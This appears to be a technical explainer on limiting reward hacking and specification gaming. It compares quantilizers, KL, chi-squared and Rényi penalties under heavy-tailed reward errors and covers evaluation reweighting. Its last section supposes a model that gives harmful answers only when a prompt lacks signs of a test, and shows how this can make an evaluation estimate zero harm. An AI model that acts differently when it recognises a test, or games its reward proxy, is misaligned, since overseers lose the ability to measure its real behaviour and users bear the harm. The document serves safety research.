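*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee depends on hidden effects being mostly bad. If the trusted policy does hidden harm of 100 in 1% of cases and hidden good of 100 in another 1%, its average hidden effect is zero. A quantilizer with s = 0.01 could pick only the harmful cases and do harm of 100 every time. When hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the trusted policy has a guarantee.

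Carey tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games with flawed proxies. Reinforcement learning exploited the proxy in all three and did worse than the quantilizers. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations in only one task. In the other two, including the only one where the guarantee applied, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

MIRI reports that quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the limits multiply. Ten separate decisions with s = 0.1 each allow a ratio of up to 10, so the whole sequence allows up to 10¹⁰. The same multiplication would make it useless to quantilize each token of a response, so the limit has to apply to whole responses or whole plans.

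How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a reply in Forethought's newsletter. When the trusted policy is a language model, sampling can replace training. An engineer can draw 100 responses, rank them by proxy reward and pick one of the top ten at random. No response is then more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. Best-of-N selection, which always takes the top response, would raise that limit to 100.

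### Why a KL penalty can fail

Developers usually restrain training with a KL penalty, which limits the average log ratio but not the largest ratio. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail completely when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential.

The proof constructs a new policy that gives a small probability, proportional to 1/t, to responses with a proxy reward above t. For example, the reference policy might produce such responses with probability t⁻³ (for t above 1), while the new policy produces them with probability 10/t and is otherwise unchanged.

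| Threshold t | Reference exceeds it | New policy exceeds it | Gain in average proxy reward | KL, in nats | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

The proxy reward rises by 15 points in both rows, while the KL divergence can be as small as we like. If the extreme scores are errors, users gain nothing. The chi-squared divergence grows as the KL divergence shrinks, because it averages the ratio itself rather than its logarithm. By the earlier limit, reweighting can move an average by at most √χ² times the standard deviation of the scores, so a gain of 15 here requires a χ² of at least 300.

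Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the same inequality to guarantee real improvement. Measure the proxy and the true reward in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and let r be their correlation there. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus an uncorrelated error with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). A new policy can shift the average of that error by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), so

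true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r

With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. In the earlier example, a catastrophic response became 10,000 times more likely with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. There χ² is about 100, so the proxy would have to rise by about six standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any true gain. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) turns a related bound into a check that a robot's planning software can run on its own weights.

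In the experiments, using a divergence at all mattered much more than which one was used. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model with a small reward model and used a larger reward model as the true reward.

| Penalty | True reward (median ± standard deviation, five runs) |
|---|---|
| None | 9.16 ± 0.80 |
| KL | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| Chi-squared | 16.94 ± 0.07 |
| Reference policy, no training | 16.37 |

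The gap between the two penalties is 0.13, about half the standard deviation of the KL runs. Both results are for the best penalty strength, which a developer who can't see the true reward would have to guess. But Laidlaw and colleagues report that chi-squared tended to work over a wider range of strengths.

For agents that act over many steps, the choice of what the penalty compares mattered more. In a simulation of insulin dosing, slightly lower doses at each step led to very different blood sugar. A policy penalised for differences in actions scored about −74,000, no better than the reference policy's −72,600. A policy penalised for differences in the situations and actions reached scored about −48,000. For a chatbot that answers once, the two comparisons are equivalent.

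### Are real reward errors heavy-tailed?

The argument of Kwa and colleagues may not describe real reward models. They examined two, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence but raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty lets true quality rise without limit.

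Kwa and colleagues reply that their search covered a tiny part of possible sequences, and that errors are probably not independent of quality. Such dependence would explain why earlier researchers saw quality fall under heavy optimisation even with light tails. They also note that their low-KL policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that training may well produce others.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, raised reward scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power to make the tails heavy. They then compared penalties from the Rényi family of divergences. Order 1 is the KL divergence, order 2 is log(1 + χ²), and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest ratio, which is what a quantilizer limits. Under the KL penalty, quality as judged by a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed.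 At orders 2 to 10, it rose and then levelled off. The same pattern appeared when they trained a policy to find nonsense token sequences that a real reward model overrates, which partly answers the objection that heavy tails are artificial.

However, they used the same penalty coefficient for every order, and a Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so part of the stability may come from a stronger penalty rather than its shape. A fairer test would tune the KL penalty to reach the same final divergence.

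Limiting χ² works only if the scores have finite variance. If the chance of a score exceeding t falls only as t^(−1.5), the policy in the earlier table gains 30 points while its χ² shrinks towards zero as t grows. Capping the largest ratio still works, because the quantilizer bound requires only a finite average.

A simpler remedy is to cap the reward. Kwa and colleagues agree that this prevents the failure, but warn that a capped reward can misstate the goal. For example, it would penalize a trading system no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

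These results all describe the best policy under a penalty, but training may stop at a different policy. For example, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) compared a weaker KL penalty with resetting the reference policy during training. The two methods have the same optimum in theory, and they reached similar scores on the reward model, but resetting gave significantly higher true reward. So the divergence doesn't predict quality by itself, though it is still worth limiting.

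### When behaviour depends on something the ratio leaves out

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Let x be the features of a prompt that the analyst uses for the weights, and z be whether the prompt shows signs of a test. With p for real use and q for the evaluation, the correct weight is

p(x, z)/q(x, z) = [p(x)/q(x)] · [p(z | x)/q(z | x)]

Weighting by x alone leaves out the second factor. That is harmless if the model ignores z, but otherwise it can ruin the estimate.

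Suppose a model never gives harmful answers to prompts that contain signs of a test, but gives them to 5% of other prompts. The evaluation prompts match real traffic perfectly in topic, length and language, but every one of them contains such a sign. So all the weights are one, the ESS is 100% and the estimated rate of harm is zero. No other set of weights would change that estimate, because every answer in the sample is harmless.

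If 2% of the evaluation prompts looked real, the right weights would be 50 for those and 0 for the rest. The estimate would then be correct on average, with an ESS of 2% of the sample. But the analyst could calculate those weights only if they knew which signs the model responds to. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) examines a similar problem in recommender systems, where the logs omit something that influenced both the recommendation and the outcome.

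This complicates the earlier advice to remove giveaways, such as a fixed phrase, before training a classifier to estimate the ratio. Removing the phrase from the classifier's input makes the two sets of prompts appear to overlap, but they don't if the model under test still receives the phrase and reacts to it. The analyst has to remove the phrase from the model's prompts too, or show that it makes no difference, for example by running the same prompts with and without it.

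A developer can also train a classifier to tell tests from real use, giving it complete inputs, including system prompts and tool results. If the classifier succeeds, the model might be able to tell them apart too, but even if it fails, the model may still use a difference the classifier missed. Replaying real conversations in full and reviewing a random sample of the model's answers in real use provide more direct evidence.
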